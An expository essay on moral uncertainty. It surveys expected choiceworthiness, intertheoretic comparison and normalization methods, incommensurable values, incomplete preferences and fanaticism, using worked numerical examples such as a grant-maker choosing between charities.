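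This is the expected utility formula, applied to uncertainty about moral theories instead of facts. MacAskill and Ord argue that treating morality as an exception would be arbitrary, because people can be unsure about biology or arithmetic, about necessary or contingent truths, and nobody thinks each subject needs its own theory of choice. They think that if people may give extra weight to bad outcomes when unsure of the facts, they should handle moral doubt the same way, so the argument doesn't depend on expected utility being the right theory for factual doubt.

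They also appeal to cases. Suppose someone could seriously harm many people to prevent a slightly greater harm to others. This person has a credence of 0.51 that causing harm is no worse than allowing it, which would make refusing a minor wrong, and a credence of 0.49 that causing harm is much worse, which would make going ahead a grave wrong. Under My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option, this person should go ahead, which seems reckless. If they maximize expected choiceworthiness, they should refuse.

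The same caution seems right in decisions about one's own life. Charlie is fairly confident that only pleasure makes his life go well, but he gives some credence to the view that achievement and friendship matter too. A machine could give him a slightly more pleasant life in which his achievements and friendships were illusions. MacAskill and Ord think plugging in would be too risky for him, even if pleasure is in fact all that matters.

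One objection is that the rule demands too much. Peter Singer argues that people in rich countries who don't give a large part of their income to the very poor act as wrongly as someone who walks past a drowning child. Under the rule, a person who doubts this argument might still have to give, in case Singer is right. MacAskill and Ord reply that if Singer's conclusion seems too demanding, that is a reason to have less credence in it, and also using that reason to reject the rule would count it twice.

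They also estimate how much credence in Singer's view would be enough to require giving. They put the cost of saving a child's life at about $3,400, and think common sense requires people to pay that much even for a one in ten chance of saving a drowning child. If so, keeping the money if Singer is right is at least ten times as bad as giving it away if he is wrong. With a credence of 0.1 in Singer's view, giving is the better choice, since 0.1 × 10 is more than 0.9 × 1. The intuition is less clear when the chance of a rescue is only one in a hundred, so someone with a credence below 0.01 may be free to keep the money.

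### Why the rule needs a common unit

The estimate of "ten times as bad" compares the stakes on two different views. The grant-maker's views don't supply such a comparison, because each row of the table has its own arbitrary unit. With a credence of 0.9 in the all-species view, the number by which we multiply the humans-only scores determines which application wins:

| Humans-only scores multiplied by | Cash | Leaflets | Disease |
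|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 18 | 14.4 |
| 20 | 29 | 18 | 31.5 |
| 100 | 109 | 18 | 103.5 |

Leaflets wins if the multiplier is below 5, Disease wins if it is between 5 and 45, and Cash wins if it is higher. Unlike the multiplier, the arbitrary zero does not affect the ranking. Adding 50 to every humans-only score, for example, would raise all three totals by 5.

It is hard to see what could make one multiplier correct. The humans-only view might be the all-species view with the animals removed, so that each person matters the same amount on both. Or people might matter more on the humans-only view, because they have all the moral importance that the other view spreads across species. Both descriptions fit the same ranking of options and gambles. MacAskill and colleagues raise a similar question about prioritarianism, which could be utilitarianism with extra concern for the worse-off or with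 less concern for the better-off.

### Using a judgement that both views share

Carr's *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* surveys several ways of finding a common unit. Jacob Ross suggested picking two options whose difference in value is undisputed and setting that difference equal on both theories. Christian Tarsney's related proposal starts from something both theories value, such as pleasure, even if only one also values beauty.

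The grant-maker's two views both value human welfare. Suppose curing one person is worth 0.2 points on the all-species scale and 0.01 points on the humans-only scale. If a cure matters equally on both views, the humans-only scores must be multiplied by 20, and Disease then scores highest.

This approach fails when different shared cases imply different rates. Utilitarianism and prioritarianism both imply that saving two people in identical circumstances is twice as good as saving one. To test whether this agreement fixes a common unit, MacAskill and colleagues consider a drug that would give Annie and Betty nine more years each, and a form of prioritarianism that takes the square root of each person's years of life. If both have lived for 16 years, saving one of them is worth 25 − 16 = 9 on the utilitarian view and √25 − √16 = 1 on the prioritarian view, so one prioritarian point equals nine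 utilitarian points. If both have lived for 64 years, the utilitarian value is still 9 but the prioritarian value is √73 − √64, or about 0.54, so one prioritarian point equals about 16.5 utilitarian points.

The case in which we set two theories' stakes equal can also settle in advance which theory prevails. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, and average utilitarianism ranks them by welfare per person. If we set their stakes equal in a world with one inhabitant, the total view will determine almost every real choice about population, because its stakes grow with the number of people. If we set them equal in a world with 10¹⁰⁰ inhabitants, the average view will determine almost every such choice instead.

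Some pairs of theories share no values. For example, one might value only happiness and the other only virtue. MacAskill proposed in 2014 that such theories could still be comparable, whatever units we use, because choiceworthiness might be a real quantity like electric charge. This would explain what makes a comparison true, but it doesn't give the grant-maker a way to find the multiplier.

### Giving each theory an equal say

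Ted Lockhart proposed in 2000 treating the best available option as equally good on every theory, and the worst as equally bad. To apply this, we subtract the lowest score in each row from every score in that row, then divide by the row's original range (highest minus lowest). On the all-species view, Cash becomes 0, Disease 0.5 and Leaflets 1. On the humans-only view, Leaflets becomes 0, Disease 0.9 and Cash 1. If the grant-maker has equal credence in both views, Disease has the highest expected score, at 0.70, against 0.50 for each of the others.

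Lockhart compared this to an election in which everyone's vote counts equally, however strongly they feel. Andrew Sepielli objected that we owe fairness to people, not to theories, and that if little is at stake according to a theory, we should represent it that way. MacAskill and colleagues accept this where the theories' stakes can be compared. Where they can't, there is no fact about the relative stakes to misrepresent, and it seems reasonable for two theories with equal credence to have equal influence over a person's decisions. They call this giving the theories an "equal say".

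In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) argue that giving value systems equal ranges does not weigh them fairly. In their example, Sophie is 99% sure of a form of utilitarianism on which value runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She gives the other 1% to an absolutist view on which every act is either permissible or absolutely wrong. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. If we equalize the ranges over all the decisions she might face, a lie is as bad on the absolutist view as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one. Even if her credence in absolutism were only one in 100 million, the lie would be as bad in expectation as 100 lives of agony, so she would have to tell the murderer the truth.

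The range depends only on the two most extreme options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to equalize the variance, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, which depends on every option. This method subtracts the mean from each score and divides by the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. Sophie's absolutist view puts every option at one end of the scale or the other, so its variance is large for its range, and this method shrinks its scores relative to those of a utilitarian view that puts most options near the middle. In the grant-maker's case at equal credence, Disease again scores highest, with 0.30 against −0.09 for Leaflets and −0.20 for Cash.

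There are two formal arguments for equalizing the variance of theories' scores. The first starts from the fact that a theory on which all options are equally good has no influence on a choice. If we treat a theory's scores for *n* options as a point in *n*-dimensional space, we can measure its influence by its distance from the nearest such theory. This distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the scores, so theories have equal influence when their variances are equal.

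The second argument adapts the idea of voting power, the chance that one person's vote decides an election. Suppose we know nothing about a person's other credences. A slight increase in their credence in one theory will sometimes change what they choose, and the change will be an improvement by that theory's standards. Theories have an equal say if the expected improvement is the same for all of them.

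Under different but still reasonable assumptions, the first argument can support equal ranges and the second another measure of spread. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively endorse variance because it is the only measure that both arguments can support. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an essay by another researcher on this problem, however, describes the search for a principled method as having failed "in a certain sense".

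### Which options should count

Setting the range by the options at hand has the same flaw as the Borda rule. In both, an option that nobody should choose can change which of the others wins. If the grant-maker, still at equal credence, also receives the migraine research application (−50 on the all-species view, 0 on the humans-only view), Cash beats Disease by 0.93 to 0.91.

This happens because the new application changes the exchange rate between the two views. Before it arrived, both rows had a range of 10, so one humans-only point was worth one all-species point. The all-species range is now 70, so one humans-only point is worth seven all-species points. Disease is 5 points better than Cash on the all-species view and 1 point worse on the humans-only view, so Cash wins whenever the rate is above 5. Equalizing the variance of these four options also puts Cash ahead of Disease, by 0.75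 to 0.73.

*Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories* (Sepielli, 2013) makes four objections to Lockhart's proposal. They are that it depends on which other options are available, that it can value the same act inconsistently in different decisions, that it can lead people to a series of choices worse than another open to them, and that it is arbitrary.

One repair is to set the range using only undominated options, meaning those that no other option beats under the Pareto principle. This excludes the migraine research, so Disease wins again. But if the application changed slightly, so that the migraine research scored 10.1 on the humans-only view, no other option would dominate it, and Cash would again beat Disease, by 0.92 to 0.91.

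Another repair is to count all the options a person could ever face. The arrival of the migraine application then makes no difference, because the application was already counted. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favour a version that weights each set of options by the person's prior probability of facing it. They show that normalising separately for each decision can lead a person to choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Normalising this way also means that a choice about whether to lie cannot have low stakes for a utilitarian and high stakes for a Kantian.

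In their book, MacAskill and colleagues tentatively take the opposite side, although two of them also worked on the paper. Counting all possible options would require knowing roughly where Disease ranks among everything anyone could do, and nobody knows that. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that they aim to say which choice is correct, and that a method people can use in practice is a separate question. This reply is awkward for anyone who accepts the rule because people need guidance when they don't know which theory is true, which was one of MacAskill and Ord's reasons for taking moral doubt into account.

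According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, any method of normalising depends to some extent on irrelevant options if it respects the Pareto principle and doesn't let one theory dictate all choices. Counting all possible options keeps the list of options the same for every decision, though it does not remove the dependence.

The exchange rate also depends on how we divide up the options. If the veganism charity submitted its application twice, the variance of both rows would change, and the value of a humans-only point would fall from 0.91 to 0.87 all-species points. MacAskill and colleagues solve this by giving each option a size, so that two copies of Leaflets together count as much as the original. But someone must choose the sizes, and different choices can lead to different exchange rates.

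### Theories without numbers

Carr calls the search for a common unit the "easy problem" and is optimistic that it has a solution. The "hard problem" is that some theories only rank options. If one theory scores two acts at −83 and 23 and another only ranks the first act above the second, the second theory has no scores to average with those of the first. Giving it even slight credence therefore makes expected choiceworthiness impossible to calculate.

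Discarding the numbers and using the Borda rule for all theories ignores information that the first theory provides, while giving the second theory evenly spaced numbers invents information. Carr also doubts that purely ordinal theories deserve any credence. Such a theory can correctly rank giving $5,000 to a malaria charity above giving it $4,999, and both above bombing a school. But on such a theory, it isn't true that bombing the school is much worse than giving $4,999, which Carr finds absurd.

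Carr's solution is to let a theory's scores be imprecise. An act's choiceworthiness may cover a range of numbers, just as Chile covers a range of latitudes, from 17 to 56 degrees south. Suppose the grant-maker has a credence of 0.9 in the all-species view and a multiplier of 20, but on the humans-only view Disease scores anywhere from 8 to 9.5. Disease's total then lies between 29.5 and 32.5, which still beats Cash at 29 and Leaflets at 18. If the range were 7 to 9.5, Disease would beat Cash on some of the numbers and lose on others, and a permissive rule would allow either.

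A purely ordinal theory is the extreme case, in which any numbers that preserve the order are allowed. The usable decision rules then forbid almost nothing except dominated options. Carr suggests that if this seems too permissive, the theory probably wasn't purely ordinal. This is plausible for Kant's ethics, since most Kantians would agree that murder is much worse than lying. But Carr's method gives little guidance for any theory that really does only rank options.

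Côté (2023) raises a more sweeping objection in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*, arguing that expected moral choiceworthiness is undefined on very minimal definitions of a moral theory, and that every theory of choice under moral uncertainty must have pathological results. If so, the problem also affects rivals such as My Favourite Theory. The grant-maker's totals are well defined once the multiplier is fixed, because they involve only two views and a few options. A defender could therefore keep the rule for short lists of theories with known scores. But anyone seriously unsure about morality probably has some credence in theories not on the list.

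### Using the person's own desires

Nicholas Makins traces the need for a common unit, and the problem of theories without numbers, to the use of the theories' own scores. Makins, in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (2025), asks instead how much the person would want each act, supposing that a given theory were true:

ED(*A*) = *p*₁*d*(*A* | *T*₁) + *p*₂*d*(*A* | *T*₂) + … + *pₙd*(*A* | *Tₙ*)

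Here *d*(*A* | *T*₁) is how strongly the person desires act *A* on the supposition that theory *T*₁ is true. This desire reflects everything the person cares about, including their own interests.

Makins gives the example of a lottery winner who can donate the money to a malaria charity or give it to close relatives. The winner has a credence of 0.4 in an impartial view on which the donation scores 1,000 and the family gift 10, and a credence of 0.6 in a family-centred view on which they score 40 and 60. The expected choiceworthiness is 424 for the donation and 40 for the family gift. But suppose the winner would want the donation only 25 units more than the family gift even when imagining that the impartial view is true, and would want the family gift 20 units more when imagining that the family-centred view is true. The expected advantage is then 0.4 × 25 = 10 for the donation and 0.6 ×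 20 = 12 for the family gift, so the winner should help the family.

All the numbers now measure one person's desires, so the method needs no exchange rate between theories. It also works for codes such as the Ten Commandments, which contain no scores or rankings, because the person can imagine that the code is correct and ask what they would want if it were. A theory with enormous stakes dominates the decision only if the person would care enormously about them.

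Richard Bradley has argued that we can't compare desires across suppositions, because a supposition is a standpoint for evaluating things and not part of what we evaluate. Makins replies that we make such comparisons all the time, for example when we find a trip to the beach more attractive if it is sunny than if it rains.

Makins may also be answering a different question. MacAskill and Ord ask what a morally conscientious person would choose, but someone who cares little about morality can follow Makins's rule perfectly and choose very selfishly. Makins accepts this, because his rule describes only the best way to satisfy a person's desires, and we can still criticize the desires. Someone who wants above all to do what is right still faces the old difficulty. A conscientious grant-maker has to decide how strongly to want Disease if only humans count, compared with how strongly to want Leaflets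 if all species do, and can't get the answer from either view.

In *Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference*, Horton and Ross also give preferences a central role but restrict which ones count. On their view, an act is permissible if it maximizes expected utility for some set of preferences that it is permissible to have. They argue that this makes the theory less demanding and leaves room for acts that are good but not required.

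### Credences that depend on the act

All these methods use a single credence for each theory. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) consider credences that also depend on which act we are assessing. In their example, a firefighting robot in a burning hospital can save either a store of scarce insulin in the left-hand room or an unconscious patient in the right-hand room. Its designers begin with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a duty-based view. The robot cannot reliably predict how many people the insulin would save, so for the left-hand room the designers multiply the credence in utilitarianism by 0.1. This leaves 0.06 and 0.4, which become about 0.13 and 0.87 after rescaling to add up to 1.

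Adjustments of this kind can violate the Pareto principle. In another version of the case, the two theories are act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its results, and two-level utilitarianism, which normally follows rules and calculates results only when the rules fail:

| | Left: credence | Left: score | Right: credence | Right: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
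| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

Both theories favour the left-hand room, but the right-hand room has the higher total. Szabo and Modgil prove that the same conflict can arise with a broad class of methods for combining theories and adjusting credences.

Szabo and Modgil compare the violation to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when we combine the groups. For example, a university can admit women at a higher rate than men in every department but at a lower rate overall, if more women apply to the departments that reject most applicants. In the robot's case, the right-hand room gets most of its weight from the theory that gives both rooms high scores. They conclude that the violation isn't necessarily a fault, and that it shows the limits of methods that ignore context.

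But the reversal depends on the arbitrary zero. If we subtract 3 from both two-level scores, the left-hand room scores 1 on both theories and the right-hand room scores 0 on both, so the left-hand room wins whatever the credences are. With one credence per theory, such a shift would change nothing. The designers could also account for unreliable predictions by changing the probabilities of the outcomes within each theory. Not knowing how many people the insulin would save is a doubt about facts, and it gives no reason to think utilitarianism is less likely to be true in one room than in the other.

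## Values with no common measure and values that claim unlimited weight

To maximize expected choiceworthiness, a person needs a score for every option on every theory they find credible. Some theories leave pairs of options unranked, so no single set of scores represents them. Others give options scores so large that they decide the choice even when the person is almost certain the theory is false.

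### Neither better nor exactly equal

The philosopher Joseph Raz described someone choosing between two successful careers, one as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better. If they were equal, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would make law the better choice. But law still doesn't seem better with the higher salary, so the careers can't have been equal.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out this small-improvement argument in a general form:

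- A is neither better nor worse than B.
- A+, a slightly improved version of A, is better than A.
- A+ is not better than B.

If A and B were equal, anything better than A would also be better than B, including A+. A and B are therefore incommensurable, which here means that neither is better and they are not exactly equal. Philosophers also use the word for values that have no common unit.

The argument applies to both grave and trivial choices. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, imagine that a flood threatens your mother, an avalanche threatens your father, and you can save only one of them. The government offers free grief counselling, but only to relatives of flood victims. You would want the counselling, so the offer slightly improves the option of saving your father, but it doesn't help you choose. Similarly, someone torn between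 bowling and a picnic may still be torn after learning that the tram to the picnic costs ten cents more.

An objection is that one option is better but the person doesn't know which. This is plausible for careers, whose results are hard to foresee, but less so for the picnic, where there is little left to find out.

### Incomparability, parity and vagueness

Raz thought that such options are incomparable. In *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy*, Constantinescu (2011) defines this as the view that it is false that the first option is better, false that it is worse and false that the two are equally good. Raz also thought that some relationships depend on incomparability, because someone who would name a price for leaving their spouse for a month doesn't value companionship in the way marriage requires.

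Ruth Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity*, asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Chang thinks that neither was, and that they weren't equally creative, but that they are still comparable. They are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. To show that they are comparable, Chang imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, from Michelangelo down to one clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor, and one small step up the series surely can't make two artists incomparable. Repeating this reasoning leads back up to Michelangelo, so Mozart is comparable with him too. But the same kind of reasoning seems to prove that a single grain of sand is a heap, since removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else.

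John Broome, in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, argues that no fourth relation is needed. "Bald" is a vague word, so for some people it is neither true nor false that they are bald, however carefully we count their hairs. "Better" may be vague too. If so, the claim that law is better than music is neither true nor false, whereas Raz thought it was false.

Broome's best-known argument, from 1997, rests on a "collapsing principle": if it is false that B is better than A, but not false that A is better than B, then A is better. Suppose we keep raising the lawyer's salary. On Raz's view, there is a range of salaries at which it is false that law is better and false that music is better, followed by a range at which law is better. The border between the two ranges is presumably vague. At a salary on this border, it is false that music is better, and neither true nor false that law is. But the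 collapsing principle implies that law is better at that salary, which contradicts the assumption that the salary is on the border. Broome concludes that the first range doesn't exist. Critics have offered many counterexamples to the principle. In more recent work, Broome gives two arguments for the vagueness view but calls neither conclusive.

These views have different implications for whether a choice can be justified. Raz thinks it is rational to choose either career because neither is worse. Chang thinks a choice can be justified between options on a par, but not between truly incomparable ones. If "better" is vague, it may also be vague which career the person should choose. None of the three explanations gives the person a reason to pick law over music.

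### Choosing when a ranking has gaps

A simple rule for incomplete rankings is to choose any option that is not worse than another available option. But a series of choices that each follow this rule can leave someone worse off. Suppose a musician turned down a legal career. She could later switch to a slightly worse legal career, and then to a musical career slightly worse than her original one. Broome thinks this is irrational only if she still endorses her earlier choices. Chang thinks she can give herself a new reason to stay in music by committing herself to it.

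Uncertainty makes the problem harder. In "Take the Sugar" (2010), the philosopher Caspar Hare imagines two prizes, A and B. You have no preference between them, and adding a dollar to either one doesn't change that. Someone tosses a coin to decide which prize goes in the left box and which in the right, then adds a dollar to the right box. You can't see inside the boxes. Hare asks whether you must take the one with the extra dollar.

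Hare leans towards a rule called prospectism. We fill the gaps in your ranking in every consistent way, and an option is permissible if it has the highest expected utility on at least one of them. Writing A+ and B+ for the prizes with the dollar, the two boxes are worth:

EU(right) = 0.5*U*(A+) + 0.5*U*(B+)

EU(left) = 0.5*U*(A) + 0.5*U*(B)

You prefer each prize with the dollar to the same prize without it, so the right-hand box always has the higher expected utility and you must take it.

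Bales and colleagues object that an option is permissible if, however things turn out, its result is no worse than the alternative. If A is in the right box, you are choosing between A+ and B, and if B is there, between B+ and A. You have no preference in either case, so you may take the left box. They also point out that Hare's requirement to take the right box no longer holds if the odds change. Suppose A goes in the right box only if a die lands on six. One way of filling the gaps makes A much more valuable than B. The left box then has the higher expected utility, because it has a five in six chance of containing A. Prospectism therefore permits taking the left box, even though the right one still has the extra dollar. A defender of Hare can reply that the dollar is no longer the only difference between the boxes, because they now offer different chances of each prize.

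Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, defend taking the dollar by looking at why people lack a preference between two options. Suppose law pays better and poetry is more fulfilling. One gamble makes you a lawyer on heads and a poet on tails. The other makes you a poet on heads and a lawyer on tails, with an extra dollar either way. Both offer the same chance of fulfilment, but the second pays a dollar more on average. You should therefore prefer the second gamble, even though you wouldn't prefer its result to the first's whichever way the coin lands.

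They also compare a job paying $160,000 with 35 days of holiday to a mystery offer, which has an equal chance of being $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. Someone might have no preference between the first job and either of these packages. But the mystery offer averages only $150,000 and 30 days, so the first job is better if the person values money and holiday in proportion to their amounts.

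If a coin will decide whether you eat an apple or poison, you shouldn't care which result brings the apple, and the same is true of an orange and poison. Francis and Gustafsson also prove from this that if the coin will decide between the apple and the orange, you shouldn't care which result brings which fruit, even if you have no preference between them. The proof assumes transitivity and the sure-thing principle, which lets you ignore any circumstances in which two gambles have the same result. If the proof is right, swapping A and B between Hare's boxes makes no difference, and you should take the box with the dollar.

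This is a strong case for taking the dollar, but taking it means giving up the appealing rule that Bales and colleagues defend. According to *Hard Choices Made Harder*, no decision theory for such preferences can satisfy together a few constraints that are each plausible on their own.

### Combining different kinds of theory

When one moral theory can't compare two options, even a tiny credence in it can prevent a person from ranking them. MacAskill and colleagues consider someone who is 99.99% sure of utilitarianism and gives the other 0.01% to a view on which nobody's wellbeing is comparable with anyone else's. They can save a hundred lives or prevent a different person's headache. Under utilitarianism, saving the lives is worth 1,000,000 and preventing the headache is worth 1. On the other view the two are incomparable, so it is consistent with that view to assign the lives a value of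 1 and the headache a value of a trillion. Preventing the headache then has an expected value of about 100 million, against just under a million for saving the lives. If an option is better only when it has the higher expected value under every consistent assignment, the person can't conclude that saving the lives is better.

MacAskill and colleagues answer that the two views have no common unit, so nothing justifies putting the trillion on the same scale as the utilitarian million. They equalize the variance of the views' scores, as described earlier, and saving the lives then ranks first however we fill the gap.

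Other theories rank every option without measuring the distances between them. Van de Poel (2025), in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, gives a hypothetical example of a government choosing a pandemic policy:

| | Utilitarian (credence 0.3) | Social justice (0.5) | Libertarian (0.2) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lockdown | 30 | 10 | 60 | 26 |
| Partial lockdown | 50 | 20 | 5 | 26 |
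| Full lockdown | 20 | 50 | 0 | 31 |

A full lockdown has the highest expected score. If we keep only the rankings and use the Borda rule, a partial lockdown wins with 0.6, against 0 for a full lockdown and −0.6 for no lockdown. Using the Borda rule for every theory can therefore change the result, even if only one of them lacks numerical scores.

MacAskill and colleagues tentatively suggest using Borda scores only for theories without numbers, and giving those scores the same variance as the other theories' scores. If only the libertarian theory lacks numbers, a full lockdown scores highest at about 27, compared with 25 for a partial lockdown and 18 for none.

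They reject first combining the theories that assign numbers and then using the Borda rule to add the rest. Suppose a theory with a credence of 4/9 ranks A first, B second and C third, but assigns no numbers. Two comparable theories score A, B and C at 20, 10 and 0 (credence 2/9) and at 0, 10 and 20 (credence 3/9). Combined, these two theories rank C first, and C wins because their total credence of 5/9 outweighs the 4/9. If the person then rejects the theory that scores A at 20, the remaining credences become 4/7 and 3/7, and A wins. Losing confidence in a theory that favours A should not make A the winner. Under the method they suggest, A wins both times.

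Van de Poel objects that all such weighing assumes moral theories are comparable, and that it doesn't let a government justify its policy to the public by giving the underlying moral reasons. Van de Poel would rather treat moral uncertainty as one consideration in a broader deliberation.

Some theories also permit acts that are not the best available. In an example from Kaczmarek and Lloyd's *Moral Uncertainty, Pure Justifiers, and Agent-Centred Options*, a runaway trolley will kill five strangers unless you stop it with your legs, which you would lose. The sacrifice is admirable but optional on a common-sense view, and required on Peter Singer's utilitarianism. If you maximize expected choiceworthiness, then however confident you are in the common-sense view, both options are permissible only if their scores happen to tie.

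Kaczmarek and Lloyd replace the single score with two. Requiring strength measures how far the reasons for an act count towards making it obligatory, and justifying strength measures how far they count towards making it permissible. An act is permissible if its justifying strength is at least as great as the requiring strength of every alternative. With a credence of 0.5 in each view, we average the strengths and apply the same test:

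| | Common sense: requiring | Common sense: justifying | Singer: both | Expected requiring | Expected justifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep your legs | 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.25 |
| Save the five | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

You may keep your legs, since 5.25 is more than 5. With eight strangers, the requiring strength of saving them would be 8, and you would have to save them. Similarly, someone unsure whether charity is obligatory may be free to spend $500 on a television, though giving the money away would still be better.

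The method can permit an act that is wrong on every theory the person finds credible. Suppose two equally credible theories each require a different act with strength 10, and both give a third act a justifying strength of 6. Each requirement has an expected strength of 5, which is less than 6, so the third act is permissible. Kaczmarek and Lloyd find this surprising but acceptable.

### Describing the options more finely

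People can sometimes avoid weighing two values by examining their options more closely. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) describes an arborist and a baker who want the same rare orange. However they divide it, any gain for one seems to be a loss for the other, until they realize that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind.

One person with two conflicting values can find a similar solution. Suppose the grant-maker can choose only Disease, which scores 15 on the all-species view and 9 on the humans-only view, or Leaflets, which scores 20 and 0. The grant-maker then notices that Disease could take two forms, which so far seemed equally likely. Treating both animals and people would score 21 and 10, and treating only people would score 9 and 8. These scores average to the original 15 and 9, but the grant-maker can now ask for the first form.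 It beats Leaflets on both views, so the exchange rate between the views no longer matters.

A closer look might instead have revealed two versions, one scoring 18 and 7 and the other 12 and 11. Neither would beat Leaflets on the all-species view, so the dilemma would remain.

London and Mohseni's theorem covers the simplest case, with two options and two values. It assumes that an option's current score on each value equals the score the person expects it to have after a closer look. It also assumes that the person's beliefs allow for a range of discoveries in which one version is at least as good as every alternative on both values and better on at least one. Under these assumptions, a closer look has some chance of resolving the dilemma without assigning weights to the values.

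The second assumption comes close to the conclusion, and the chance could be tiny. The theorem is still a reason to look for better versions of an option before arguing about weights. London and Mohseni also prove a result for a person with a single scale of value. If the versions of their best option might differ in value, a free closer look at it has a positive expected benefit, because the person can pick the better version. If looking takes effort, the person should stop when the effort of another look outweighs its expected benefit.

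### When a tiny credence decides

A theory with complete scores and a known exchange rate can still cause trouble. Suppose the grant-maker has a credence of 0.001 in a view on which bacteria matter morally, and 0.999 in views on which they don't. Protecting soil bacteria is worse than Disease by 1 unit on the ordinary views. But because there are so many bacteria, it is better by 1,000,000 units on the bacterial view. Its expected advantage is:

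0.001 × 1,000,000 − 0.999 × 1 = 999.001

The grant-maker should therefore protect the bacteria, even with a credence of only two in a million. A decision rule is fanatical if it ranks a tiny chance of a large enough payoff above a guaranteed modest one.

In Kaczmarek and Lloyd's own example, a person is 99.9% sure of a theory on which one option is harmful and scores −100, while the alternative scores 10. On the other theory, which has a credence of 0.1%, the first option scores 1,000,000 and the alternative scores 10. The first option wins with an expected score of 900.1 against 10, although choosing it seems reckless. Their two-score method has a similar problem with permissions. If a theory with a credence of 0.1% gives a bad act a justifying strength of 100,000, the expected strength of 100 may be enough to permit it.

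Infinite stakes pose an even greater problem. MacAskill and colleagues describe Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He is 99% confident in utilitarianism, on which lying is better by 9.99 units, and 1% confident in an absolutist view on which lying is always wrong, whatever the consequences. If we represent the absolutist view by giving lying a score of −∞, the expected choiceworthiness of lying is also −∞, and it would still be −∞ if Doug's confidence in that view were only one in a trillion.

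Telling the truth doesn't solve Doug's problem, because he should also have some credence in a view on which letting the ten people die is infinitely wrong. Both options then have an expected score of −∞. If an act might also be infinitely right, its expected score is undefined, since ∞ − ∞ has no definite value. MacAskill and colleagues think that every option anyone faces has an undefined expected score once infinite scores are allowed, so the rule never yields a recommendation.

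### The cost of limiting extreme theories

Jacob Ross suggested giving fanatical theories at most an infinitesimal credence, one smaller than any ordinary positive number. MacAskill and colleagues think this is overconfident, since Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe, on some readings, held absolutist views.

A more modest proposal is to ignore credences below some cut-off, such as 0.001. But the result depends on how we count theories, as it does under My Favourite Theory. We would consider the bacterial view if our credence in it were 0.0015, but ignore it if we divided it into two equally likely versions. Many theories below the cut-off could also favour the same act, and it might be quite likely that one of them is right.

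Another remedy is to put an upper limit on value. For example, if *N* is the total amount of good in the history of the world, we could set its value at *N* ÷ (*N* + 1,000), which is always less than 1, so no payoff could add more than 1. But choices would then depend on how much good there has already been. Suppose we can add 1,000 units of good for certain or take a 10% chance of adding 1,000,000. If there has been no good so far, the certain gain adds 0.5 and the gamble about 0.1. If there have already been 1,000,000 units, both add very little, but the gamble adds about 50 times as much as the certain gain. A decision about malaria could therefore depend on how happy people were thousands of years ago. Hayden Wilkinson, whose argument Kaczmarek and Lloyd summarize, makes this point about Ancient Egypt and applies it to every theory that rejects fanaticism.

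We could also normalize the theories' scores. If Disease and the bacteria project are the only options, normalizing makes the gap between them the same size on both views, and Disease wins easily. But it also hides any real difference in stakes, as Sepielli objected to Lockhart's proposal. MacAskill and colleagues therefore normalize only theories without a common unit. Bargaining methods, which treat theories as parties to a negotiation, also limit how much an extreme theory can win.

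None of these normalization methods works directly on infinite scores. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that absolutism might provide only a ranking of acts, in which case its ranking would be given Borda scores and Doug should lie. But an absolutist may insist that lying is incomparably worse than letting people die, and a ranking leaves that out.

MacAskill and colleagues also suggest comparing the theories differently. Doug could assume that a lie is equally wrong on utilitarianism and absolutism, rather than that a life is equally valuable on both. Saving lives would then matter infinitely more on utilitarianism than on absolutism. Doug should divide his credence between this new comparison and the original one, and he should lie even if his credence in the new comparison is only about a hundredth of his credence in absolutism. They admit that the original comparison seems more natural.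 Their remedy also sets one infinite stake against another, so the decision still depends on very small credences.

### Whether to accept fanaticism

Some philosophers accept fanaticism because they think rejecting it is worse. Kaczmarek and Lloyd cite an argument by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, which we can illustrate with a series of gambles. The first is a guaranteed 10 units. The next is a 99% chance of 100 units, and each later gamble multiplies the probability by 0.99 and the payoff by 10. Every gamble seems better than the one before it. After 688 steps, the probability has fallen below 0.001 and the payoff is a 1 followed by 689 zeros. If "better than" is transitive, that last gamble is better than the guaranteed 10.

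To avoid this conclusion, someone must either give up transitivity or hold that at some point no increase in the payoff, however large, justifies a slightly lower chance of success. Refusing at that point seems excessively cautious, but many people will find it easier to accept than staking everything on the last gamble.

MacAskill and colleagues' main reply is that ordinary expected value theory has the same problem. There is some chance that only churchgoers enter an infinitely good heaven, or that future science will produce astronomical amounts of good. Nobody has a fully satisfactory way to handle such possibilities, and a solution for factual doubt will probably work for moral doubt too. Kaczmarek and Lloyd add that strange results may be unavoidable for people with unusual credences.

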